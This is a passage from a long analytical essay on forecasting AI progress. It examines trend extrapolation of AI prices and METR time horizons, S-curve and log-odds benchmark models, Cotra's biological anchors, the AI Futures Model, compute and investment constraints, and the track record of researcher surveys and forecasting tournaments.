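σ is the typical size of a shock, τ is how far ahead the forecast looks, and m is the number of past changes in the record. The first term is the accumulation of future shocks. The second comes from having estimated the drift from a limited record, and it grows with the square of the horizon because a small error in the slope takes the forecast further off course every year. The two terms are equal when the forecast looks as far ahead as the record goes back. Beyond that point, the main problem is not knowing the true slope.

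Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies with about 6,400 hindcasts of up to 20 years, most of them using only six years of data. Errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This seems to be because shocks persist from one year to the next, so a year of unusually fast improvement tends to be followed by another. With a correction for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones well.

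That is an impressive result for a method that uses no knowledge of the technologies, but it relies partly on hindsight. The researchers started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. One of these was nuclear power, which had become more expensive, and someone forecasting in the 1960s could not have known to leave it out.

### An error band for AI prices

Roodman and Bye have about three years (12 quarters) of good price data, over which prices fell by an average of 47% a quarter. If prices kept falling at that rate for eight more quarters, they would end up at 0.53⁸, or about 1/160, of today's level. A question that costs 30 cents to answer today would then cost about 0.19 cents.

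The error band also needs a figure for the noise. Suppose σ is 0.2 a quarter, which means that the price typically falls by somewhere between 35% and 57%. The variance is then:

0.2² × (8 + 8²/12) = 0.53

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 0.73. Because the scale is logarithmic, this means a factor of e^0.73, or 2.1, in either direction. The forecast is a fall of between 77-fold and 330-fold, and about a third of outcomes should lie outside that range.

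The quarterly noise of 0.2 is an assumption and may well be too low. Farmer and Lafond found that the technologies that improve fastest are also the most erratic. The price of DNA sequencing, the fastest in their data, fell by an average of 57% a year, but its yearly shocks were almost as large as the trend. They fitted two curves relating noise to the rate of improvement. Extended to AI, the gentler curve implies quarterly noise of about 0.5 and the steeper one about 1. Both are long extrapolations, because on a logarithmic scale AI prices are falling three times as fast as those of DNA sequencing.

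| Assumption about noise | One-standard-deviation factor | Fall in price over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 a quarter, independent shocks | 2.1 | 77-fold to 330-fold |
| 0.2 a quarter, shocks in runs | 2.6 | 61-fold to 420-fold |
| 0.5 a quarter, independent shocks | 6.2 | 26-fold to 1,000-fold |

Even the widest of these bands implies that AI will become much cheaper, but a range that wide would be of little use to a company setting a budget.

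### When the trend itself changes

In the formula, the drift is unknown but constant, whereas real trends sometimes bend. Farmer and Lafond's data contain several clear breaks. They did not model these separately, but the breaks do contribute to the errors they measured, and they concluded that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. That conclusion is based on an average across dozens of technologies, and three years of AI prices is too short a record to show how often AI's own trend breaks.

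A plausible break in the trend would make the price forecast badly wrong. If price declines across the whole market slowed tomorrow to 32% a quarter, the rate that Roodman and Bye found for two-year-old scores, prices would fall only 22-fold in two years. With noise of 0.2, the formula gives odds of about 1 in 300 for a fall that small. Those odds are too low, because some prices are already falling at that rate.

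The forecast therefore depends on how long ago a model first reached the score in question. If a model has only just reached it, and the price falls by 66% a quarter at first, easing to 32%, the total fall over two years is about 350-fold. If the score is already two years old, 22-fold is the better guess. The 160-fold forecast averages over both cases.

### Extending the time-horizon line

Forecasters extend METR's time horizons in the same way. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. If the horizon doubles every four months, roughly the pace since 2023, it doubles six times in two years and reaches about 770 hours, or 19 working weeks. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it reaches about 130 hours, or just over three working weeks.

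The starting value is uncertain too. Lee gives METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the faster pace. Two people who accept the same data and the same slope can therefore disagree by more than a year about when a model will reach a given horizon.

| Horizon in February 2028 | Starting from 5 hours | From 12 hours | From 66 hours |
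|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 54 hours | 130 hours | 710 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months | 320 hours | 770 hours | 4,200 hours |

The slow trend from the high starting value reaches almost the same point as the fast trend from the central value. A smaller correction, leaving out METR's public tasks, lowers the Opus 4.6 figure to about 7 hours, a difference equal to three months of progress at the faster pace. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to a different set of machine-learning tasks and puts the same model higher, at about 38 hours, with a doubling time of 4.8 months. The two sets of tasks give fairly similar doubling times, but the time horizons differ threefold.

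The next measurement did little to settle which pace was right. Starting from 12 hours in February, the horizon would have reached about 16 hours by May at the slow pace and about 20 at the fast one. METR's May figure for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", which fits both.

*METR Time Horizons* predicts that the slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up too much compute to keep growing so quickly. But extending the older trend has already failed once. A forecaster who started from GPT-4's four-minute time horizon in March 2023 and doubled it every seven months would have expected about two hours by February 2026. The low end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is more than twice that.

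Both forecasts for 2028 also go beyond the tasks METR used, none of which takes a person more than 30 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Nguyen and Fithian point out that nobody knows how much harder tasks get for AI as they take people longer than that. If a 500-hour project is hardly more difficult for a model than a 50-hour one, a modest improvement could raise the horizon sharply. If difficulty climbs steeply, the horizon could stall while models keep getting better at the same rate. Extending the line therefore requires guessing both how fast models will improve and how much that improvement will lengthen the horizon.

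Predicting real work from benchmark tasks requires a further conversion. Naam found a 33-fold gap between benchmark horizons and those on OpenAI's own research tasks. If that gap stayed fixed, real work would lag benchmarks by about five doublings, or 20 months at the faster pace. The lag is increasing if the gap is growing.

### Has the curve already started to bend?

No exponential trend lasts forever. Many technologies follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, then slows and flattens at a ceiling. Absolute growth is fastest at the inflection point, halfway up.

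*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to METR's data for 15 record-setting models up to November 2025. It puts the inflection point at June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper was published. METR's measurements from around that date were 1.5 to 2.5 hours, so the curve implies a ceiling of about twice that, or three to five hours.

Within weeks, METR measured Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. It had revised its tasks by then, but the revision had lengthened GPT-5's horizon by only 55%, too little to explain the difference. By squared error in hours, the S-curve had fitted the earlier data much more closely than METR's exponential. That test gives nearly all the weight to the last few models, because an error of a few seconds on GPT-2 adds almost nothing to the total. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair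 and said they were not offering a rigorous forecast. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast is.

Data from the early part of an S-curve contain almost no information about its ceiling. On a standard S-curve, the growth rate is the initial rate multiplied by (1 − h/L), where h is the current horizon and L is the ceiling. At a horizon of 4 hours, growth would have slowed by 4% if the ceiling were 100 hours and by 0.04% if it were 10,000. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 has a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, which is far too wide to detect either slowdown. METR rejects S-curve fits because tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings. For the same reason, a good exponential fit is no evidence that the ceiling is far away.

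Ge and colleagues also propose a model in which ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves can keep rising steeply as long as a new curve takes over when the last one flattens. If that describes AI, the line on METR's chart has stayed straight because breakthroughs arrived in time, and extending it assumes that another will.

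### Forecasting benchmark scores

Benchmark scores have a known ceiling, so an S-curve is the natural choice for them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) tracked the best score to date on major benchmarks from 2020 to 2025. It found that the score rose on every benchmark and that different benchmarks passed 90% at different times.

On an S-curve, early gains look trivial. The solution is to forecast the log-odds of success instead of the percentage:

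log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the score as a fraction. At 2%, a model gets one question right for every 49 it gets wrong, and the log-odds are −3.89. At 4% they are −3.18, a gain of 0.71. Going from 10% to 20% adds a similar 0.81, while going from 10% to 12% adds only 0.20. Todd, who had been forecasting AI progress since early 2025, writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that his early forecasts were too low partly because he hadn't appreciated this.

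In theory, the log-odds of a score should rise in a straight line if ability rises steadily, because in the equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, each extra unit of ability adds the same amount to the log-odds. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) fits this kind of trend only to models at the frontier.

Suppose the best score on a new benchmark is 2% in January and 4% in July. A straight line through the percentages and a straight line through the log-odds give very different forecasts:

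| Time since first score | Straight line in percentages | Straight line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4% | 4% |
| 1 year | 6% | 8% |
| 2 years | 10% | 26% |
| 3 years | 14% | 60% |
| 4 years | 18% | 86% |

The log-odds forecast is more realistic but very sensitive to its first few points. On a benchmark with 100 questions, the two scores would be two correct answers and then four. The forecast for year two would be 75% if the first model had got one right instead of two, and 9% if it had got three right. A careful forecaster would wait for higher scores or use several benchmarks.

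The formula also needs adjusting when the true limits are not 0% and 100%. Guessing raises the floor on multiple-choice tests above 0%, and wrong answer keys can keep even a perfect model below 100%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* includes S-curves with four adjustable numbers, enough to fit a floor, ceiling, midpoint and steepness. Estimating each extra number takes more data, and the ceiling is hard to estimate until scores get near it.

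### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made the most ambitious extrapolation. In a 2001 essay and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued that technological progress is exponential and that the exponential rate itself rises, because people use each generation of tools to build the next. He calculated that the 21st century would see about 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Individual technologies run into limits, but Kurzweil argued that a new one always takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. This is the same pattern as Ge and colleagues' staggered S-curves, except that Kurzweil was confident the next curve would arrive.

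The best evidence for the law is the price of computation, which fell faster and faster over much of the 20th century. Nagy and colleagues accept that computing has improved faster than exponentially over long periods. They take this as a sign that Moore's law is a good approximation only over short periods.

Kurzweil's broader evidence is much weaker. One well-known chart plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, with how long ago each one happened on one axis and the time until the next on the other. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line that seems to lead to explosive change in the near future. The biologist PZ Myers accused Kurzweil of picking events to fit the line. Kurzweil replied that he had combined 15 lists, most of them drawn up by other people.

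Using more lists doesn't help if all their compilers remember recent events in more detail. Suppose someone picks three milestones from the last 10 to 100 years, three from the last 100 to 1,000, and so on back to the origin of life. If the milestones are evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale, each is about 2.2 times as old as the next, and the gap between neighbours is always about 54% of the older one's age, so the chart has to be a straight line whatever the events are. A scholar in 1500 who followed the same rule would have drawn the same line, pointing to an explosion of change in 1500. The writer Kevin Kelly made a similar objection in his 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*.

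METR's chart is less open to this objection because it plots a measured quantity for each record-setting model, so nobody has to decide which models were historic. But the forecast still depends heavily on the trend's starting date. Extending the trends in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) from a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 gives about 160 hours in February 2028 with the trend since 2019, 570 hours with the trend since 2023, and 3,500 hours with the trend since 2024.

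## What do forecasts built on compute, money and research effort predict, and what could upset them?

Some forecasters project how much compute developers will be able to buy and how fast research will improve their methods, then estimate what ability this will produce. They can revise such a forecast when they learn of a chip shortage or a funding cut, whereas a trend line is based only on past results and can't reflect such news until the results change. But they need a way to convert compute and research into ability, and nobody has measured that conversion for systems much better than today's.

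### Biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The answer depended on how much compute such a model would need with 2020 methods and how much a developer could buy in each later year.

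Nobody knew how much compute it would need, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide. Epoch AI's summary of the report lists six estimates, or "biological anchors", and the weight she gave to each:

| Anchor | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Everything a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-like network that gets useful feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
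| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-like network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-like network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Everything nervous systems have computed since the first neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all six were much too low. A network that gets feedback on whether a change helped only after days needs far more data, and so more compute, than one that gets it within seconds.

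Cotra then projected how much compute developers could afford. She assumed that the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years and that better methods would halve the compute needed every two to three years. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the biggest economy's output. The median date for transformative AI was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. The report gave an 8% chance that it would arrive before 2030 and a 78% chance that it would arrive before 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that these results were close to her overall view at the time.

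We can check the arithmetic with one anchor. The anchor with the largest weight required about 300 billion times the roughly 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3, the leading model of 2020. Under Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, closing the gap takes 29 years, until 2049.

### The parameter that was wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander compares the report with what happened, drawing on John Crox's 2025 review of a successor model by the researcher Tom Davidson. The forecasts had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year. That is more than 2.5-fold, presumably because Cotra expected training runs to grow quickly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards. Effective compute actually grew 10.7-fold a year, through 3.6-fold growth in physical compute and a 3-fold gain from better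 methods.

Cotra and Davidson had expected better methods to contribute only 1.3-fold a year. This implies that they forecast about 2.8-fold growth in physical compute, which was not far off. On a logarithmic scale, the forecast for methods accounts for about three-quarters of the total error. Developers reach the anchor in our example in 2041 with 3.6-fold annual growth, or in 2031 with 10.7-fold growth. When Crox put the newer numbers into Davidson's model, which also allows for AI's help with research, its date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved to 2030.

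The estimate for methods came mainly from OpenAI's study of AlexNet, in which the compute needed for a fixed image-recognition score halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test. She warned that she had spent less time on this parameter than on any other. Using the unadjusted 16-month figure would have moved the date in our example only from 2041 to 2037, so the adjustment was a smaller problem than the lack of other studies.

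The report was also too confident, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research pointed out that it treated quantities such as algorithmic progress as fixed numbers. If Cotra had given each a range, early dates would have looked more likely, and readers would have seen how much the forecast depended on algorithmic progress.

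A reader of the post-mortem suggested that social pressure had partly determined Cotra's forecast in advance, and that if she had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied in the Astral Codex Ten comments that she had little freedom, since only one suitable study existed. The reader then pointed out that Cotra shortened her forecast in 2022 through about five changes, none of them simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. The revision shows that the model could have produced an earlier date, but not that anyone chose its inputs to please people.

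*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating the compute AGI needs is the hard part, and that later forecasters who praised Cotra's Bio Anchors model discarded its anchors. Nobody can test the anchors yet either, because transformative AI has not arrived, so Alexander can check Cotra's growth rates against data but can compare her predicted date only with other forecasts.

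The anchors matter less when effective compute grows quickly. If the true requirement is 1,000 times higher than Cotra thought, the forecast date moves back seven and a half years if effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, but only three years if it grows 10.7-fold. A forecaster in 2020 therefore had more to gain from studying algorithmic progress than from refining estimates of the brain.

### From time horizons to automated research

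The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) bases its forecast on METR's time horizons instead of the brain. The model's inputs are the leading developer's compute for training and experiments, the developer's human researchers, and the work done by the developer's own AI. Together these inputs determine how fast effective compute grows, and the time horizon rises with effective compute.

The forecaster then has to choose, largely by guesswork, the horizon at which AI becomes an "automated coder". At that point, a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the spring of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, cut his estimate from three years of human work to one year, at 80% reliability, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

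An automated coder can set up experiments quickly, but someone still has to decide which ones are worth running. The model treats this skill, which the group calls research taste, as a separate quantity that also improves with effective compute. Once AI matches the best human researcher at it, the company no longer needs human researchers. The time from there to superintelligence depends on how quickly taste keeps improving as ideas get harder to find. Kokotajlo sets the speed of that improvement at 3.0. His colleague Eli Lifland had it at 2.1 until August 2026, when he raised it to 2.3. According to the AI Futures Project, lowering this number alone from 3.0 to 2.1 increases the time between automated coder and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

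The group had used a simpler model for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that it published in April 2025. With typical settings, that model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than an automated coder, in January 2027. The new model predicted December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that milestone. The old model had ignored diminishing returns and had a bug that overstated the usefulness of partial automation. Slower growth in compute and staff, the inclusion of compute for experiments, and revised parameters each added about a year.

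Most of the delay therefore came from repairs to the model. The later moves in the other direction owed more to new evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their main reason was that time horizons had kept doubling every four months or so. The table shows their medians for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, mostly from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026):

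| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In its next update, in August 2026, the group moved its dates slightly earlier again. According to a reader's comment on that AI Futures Project post, Kokotajlo's new median was November 2028, with a 23% chance by the end of 2027. Within sixteen months, his forecast had slipped by about two and a half years and then moved most of the way back. These changes were small compared with his earlier ones, as his median in 2018 was about 2070.

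### One parameter, two decades

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the model for having 33 parameters, which makes it hard to understand and easy to overfit. One parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less progress than the one before, and changing it alone can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and leaves out time horizons.

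Kokotajlo had reported a milder version of the problem when the model came out. If every doubling of the time horizon takes the same amount of progress, his date for an automated coder moves five years later, to 2034, or only to 2030 with the faster doubling time seen since 2024. He preferred the version in which doublings get easier. He argued that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, so the horizon must at some point rise without limit. That is a reason to expect the curve to bend upward eventually, but not by any particular date.

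In August the AI Futures Project accepted that its reliance on time horizons was a huge weakness and added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

The simplest version of the uplift method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo thinks that AI currently makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. If AI currently speeds programmers up by only 1.2-fold, the top of the range METR had measured, the date becomes May 2029. Even a large disagreement about current uplift thus moves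 the date by only a year, whereas the disputed parameter in the time-horizon method could move it by two decades.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. It is only a modest reason, because the same people chose the parameters for each method and concede that they may have leaned toward numbers that confirmed their views. The estimate of how fast uplift is growing relies partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, which are weak evidence. Readers also pointed out a problem with using revenue, which can rise because of adoption or generous financing while the models stay the same.

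### Will the inputs keep growing?

Every model of this kind has to assume something about chips, power, data and money. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, examines whether each can keep growing until the end of the decade. It projects these trends:

| Input | Recent or projected growth per year | What it implies by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training run | 4-fold to 5-fold | 1,000 times the largest runs of 2025 |
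| Installed capacity of leading AI chips | 2.3-fold | Large jobs spread over several data centres |
| Electrical power for frontier AI | 2.1-fold | Gigawatts for the largest models |
| Training data | 2.7-fold | More synthetic data, images and video |
| Revenue of frontier developers | 3-fold | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

Epoch's researchers found no compelling reason for any of these trends to stop before 2030. They thought the developments most likely to prove them wrong were a change in investor sentiment, strict regulation, a shortage of chips or power, and the automation of research. They declined to give a date for general intelligence because nobody knows how much more compute it needs or whether compute alone is enough.

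**Chips.** Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while, because a single run used only about 2.5% of installed capacity in 2025. If training compute grows 4-fold a year and capacity 2.3-fold, the largest run of 2030 would occupy about 40% of the world's leading AI chips. At 5-fold, it would need more chips than exist. Longer runs would reduce the number needed at once, but training compute can't grow that fast for long after 2030 unless chip production speeds up. Capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, slightly faster than Epoch AI projected, but demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch's guide to AI chips, updated that month.

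The largest training runs of 2030 would use about as much electricity as a large city. Supplying it is more a local problem than a global one, since *AI in 2030* puts all AI data centres at between 1.2% and a little over 2% of world electricity demand. A developer has to find a site where the grid can deliver several gigawatts, or split the work across several sites.

**Data.** Good human-written text is running short, but reasoning models have made this less of an obstacle because developers can use compute to produce new data. A model can attempt a mathematics problem many times, and the successful attempts become training material. This works best where a computer can check the answer. Lifland thinks his group's model may underestimate the data shortage because it assumes that data improve in step with algorithms, so he makes his own forecast dates slightly later.

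**Money.** *AI in 2030* estimates that the chips and buildings for the largest training run of 2030 would cost about $200 billion. Industry revenue was ahead of the projected trend in October 2026, having grown 4.2-fold in a year, but spending is rising just as quickly. Anthropic's compute bill was running at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. If it kept growing 4-fold a year for three more years, it would reach around $2.6 trillion a year, nearly a tenth of the US economy. Its spending will have to grow more slowly well before then.

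Investors may slow AI spending sooner. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on November 5 and closed about 12% below its October record. Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) says that investors worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' election victory would slow data centre construction. Lower share prices make new data centres harder to finance, though they do not cancel those already half built.

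Alexander guesses that even a collapse in investment would delay AI progress by only a year or two. He expects Google or another rich company to hire its rivals' researchers and buy their data centres cheaply, and Nvidia's profit margins leave it plenty of room to cut chip prices. A reader replied that a crash would also stop investment in new chip factories. The world would then add about the same amount of compute each year instead of a growing amount. This objection matters more for a forecast based on inputs, because existing data centres can keep research going but can't keep compute growing exponentially.

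### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how much such a slowdown would matter. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. F is whatever function converts effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation is Tadepalli's law of motion with E, the compute used for experiments, in place of research output. As before, a lower λ or a higher β means slower progress.

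If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Slower growth in compute therefore slows progress through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments. Because time horizons and compute had both grown at fairly steady rates since 2019, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that the two growth rates are proportional. If compute grew half as fast on a logarithmic scale, time horizons would then double every fourteen months instead of every seven.

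They tested this on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share a training method but differ in compute. A single slope relating compute to time horizon fitted both families well (R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after correcting for models trained on too little text for their size). The largest models fell slightly below the line, and two families is a small sample.

They then used OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute grows at about the old pace until around 2028 and more slowly after that. Under those forecasts, models would reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would reach one month seven years later than if the simple trend continued.

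A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them happens after it begins. Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months for three years and every fourteen months after that. Models still reach a milestone five doublings away on time, but they reach one ten doublings away almost three years late.

The forecast of a delay is sound if compute is the limit, but the dates already look too late. If the 50% time horizon doubles every four months from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it would reach a working month in mid-2027, before the forecast slowdown begins. That faster pace is also a problem for the theory, because OpenAI's research compute grew at a steady rate from 2018 to 2025, yet time horizons began growing faster around 2024, so the two did not stay proportional. The model also leaves out research labour. If people or AI systems supply increasing amounts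 of it while compute growth slows, progress will slow by less than the model predicts.

The theory may be too optimistic in another respect, because it treats an efficiency gain as equally useful at every scale. The experiments with LSTMs and Transformers suggest that part of the measured gain comes from older inventions that help more as training runs get larger. Suppose physical compute grows 4-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, and that 1.6-fold of the efficiency gain comes from this effect of scale. New methods and better data supply the remaining 1.9-fold. If compute growth stops, the yearly factors change as follows:

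| | Physical compute | Effect of scale | New methods and data | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing | 4 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 12 |
| Compute stops growing | 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

A forecaster who treated efficiency as independent of scale would expect effective compute to keep growing 3-fold a year after the halt, or 27-fold over three years. If the effect of scale disappears, growth would be only 1.9-fold a year, or about 7-fold over three years. If time horizons follow effective compute, a four-month doubling time would then lengthen to sixteen months, rather than the nine the forecaster expected. The 1.9-fold annual gain would probably shrink too, since researchers would have no additional compute for experiments. In Whitfill and colleagues' equations, a permanent halt eventually reduces the growth rate of efficiency to zero.

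### Reasoning models and the next surprise

A forecaster in early 2024 could have predicted compute, chips and spending perfectly and still underestimated AI progress. Epoch's capabilities index had been rising 8 points a year, which would have added 20 points between April 2024 and October 2026. At the new pace of about 15 points a year, it would add over 37 in the same period. The difference equals more than two years of progress at the old rate. The most likely cause of the speedup is reinforcement learning for reasoning, a training method that no input-based forecasting model included.

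*AI in 2030* argues that this was less of a surprise than it appears, because many researchers had said that models would need a better way to use extra compute at inference, and the method worked only once models were large enough. Alexander thinks the advance was too small to be the kind of new paradigm that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early critic of Cotra's report, had expected to make her calculation obsolete. Both points are fair, but neither would have helped anyone forecast the date or size of the jump. A model based on effective compute can include a new method afterwards as a rise in efficiency, but this describes the jump rather than predicting it.

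It was just as hard to tell how long the effect would last. In December 2025 Kokotajlo, too, expected the growth of reinforcement learning to run into a compute limit, and thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. Three months later, he shortened his estimate of the doubling time because of the new data.

Forecasts can allow for such breaks by giving them a yearly probability. Alexander counts two clear changes of pace in the history of AI, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and the other in time horizons around 2024. Two in about sixteen years would mean roughly a 40% chance of another within the next four. Two cases are hardly enough for an estimate, but leaving breaks out of a forecast amounts to assuming that they won't happen. Kokotajlo suggests that current training may be weak at two things, continual learning on the job and learning from as little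 data as people need. A method that overcame either weakness could produce another jump.

### Limits set by law

Regulation could instead slow AI progress. The AI Futures Project decided in August 2026 to leave regulation out of its forecasts, so its dates now show how soon each milestone could arrive if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's proposal to slow research and delay superintelligence until 2040, much later than its own dates.

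*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, describes three major proposals by members of the US Congress, none of which is law. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which would delay the public's access more than the developer's own research. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

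The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to a legal limit on progress because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. An input model could represent a limit on compute as a smaller value for C or E. A limit on capability growth would restrict the result directly, however much compute developers had, so the forecast would depend on how regulators measured capabilities and whether developers complied. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in May 2027, they would begin in November 2028, the month of Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches the top human experts.

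## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

It is too early to score Kokotajlo's forecast for 2028, but many shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. Most predicted slower progress than occurred, though the size of the error varied with who made them and what they predicted.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Since 2023, her team has invited every researcher it could find who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation doesn't mention risk, and the team pays participants, so that people without strong views also reply. Each respondent gets a random selection of questions, some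 of which have several wordings.

Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. One question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, researchers in the first survey thought this had a 50% chance of happening by 2061. In later surveys the date was 2059, then 2047 and, in December 2024, 2042. When the 2024 question was about automating every occupation instead, the date was 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace's team does not know why they are 56 years apart.

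Their answers on mathematics are just as hard to reconcile. Todd reports that the researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054, twelve years after they expected machines to be better than humans at everything. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives the 2023 answer as 27 years away, or about 2050, which is slightly earlier.

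Less than two years later, on September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow, after thousands of agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that on November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. The community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

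This was a very large miss, but the sample leaves out many of the people best placed to forecast well. Only 10% of those invited in 2024 replied, leaving 1,580 usable responses, and employees of the leading companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates. Researchers have not always underestimated the pace of progress. After ChatGPT came out, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed 32 milestones from the 2016 survey and judged the forecasts "just right" overall.

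### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts about world events. They answered 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds. By the time of Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 questions had known answers. Four of those concerned AI scores, and the table shows how likely each group had thought the actual result:

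| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge exam) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
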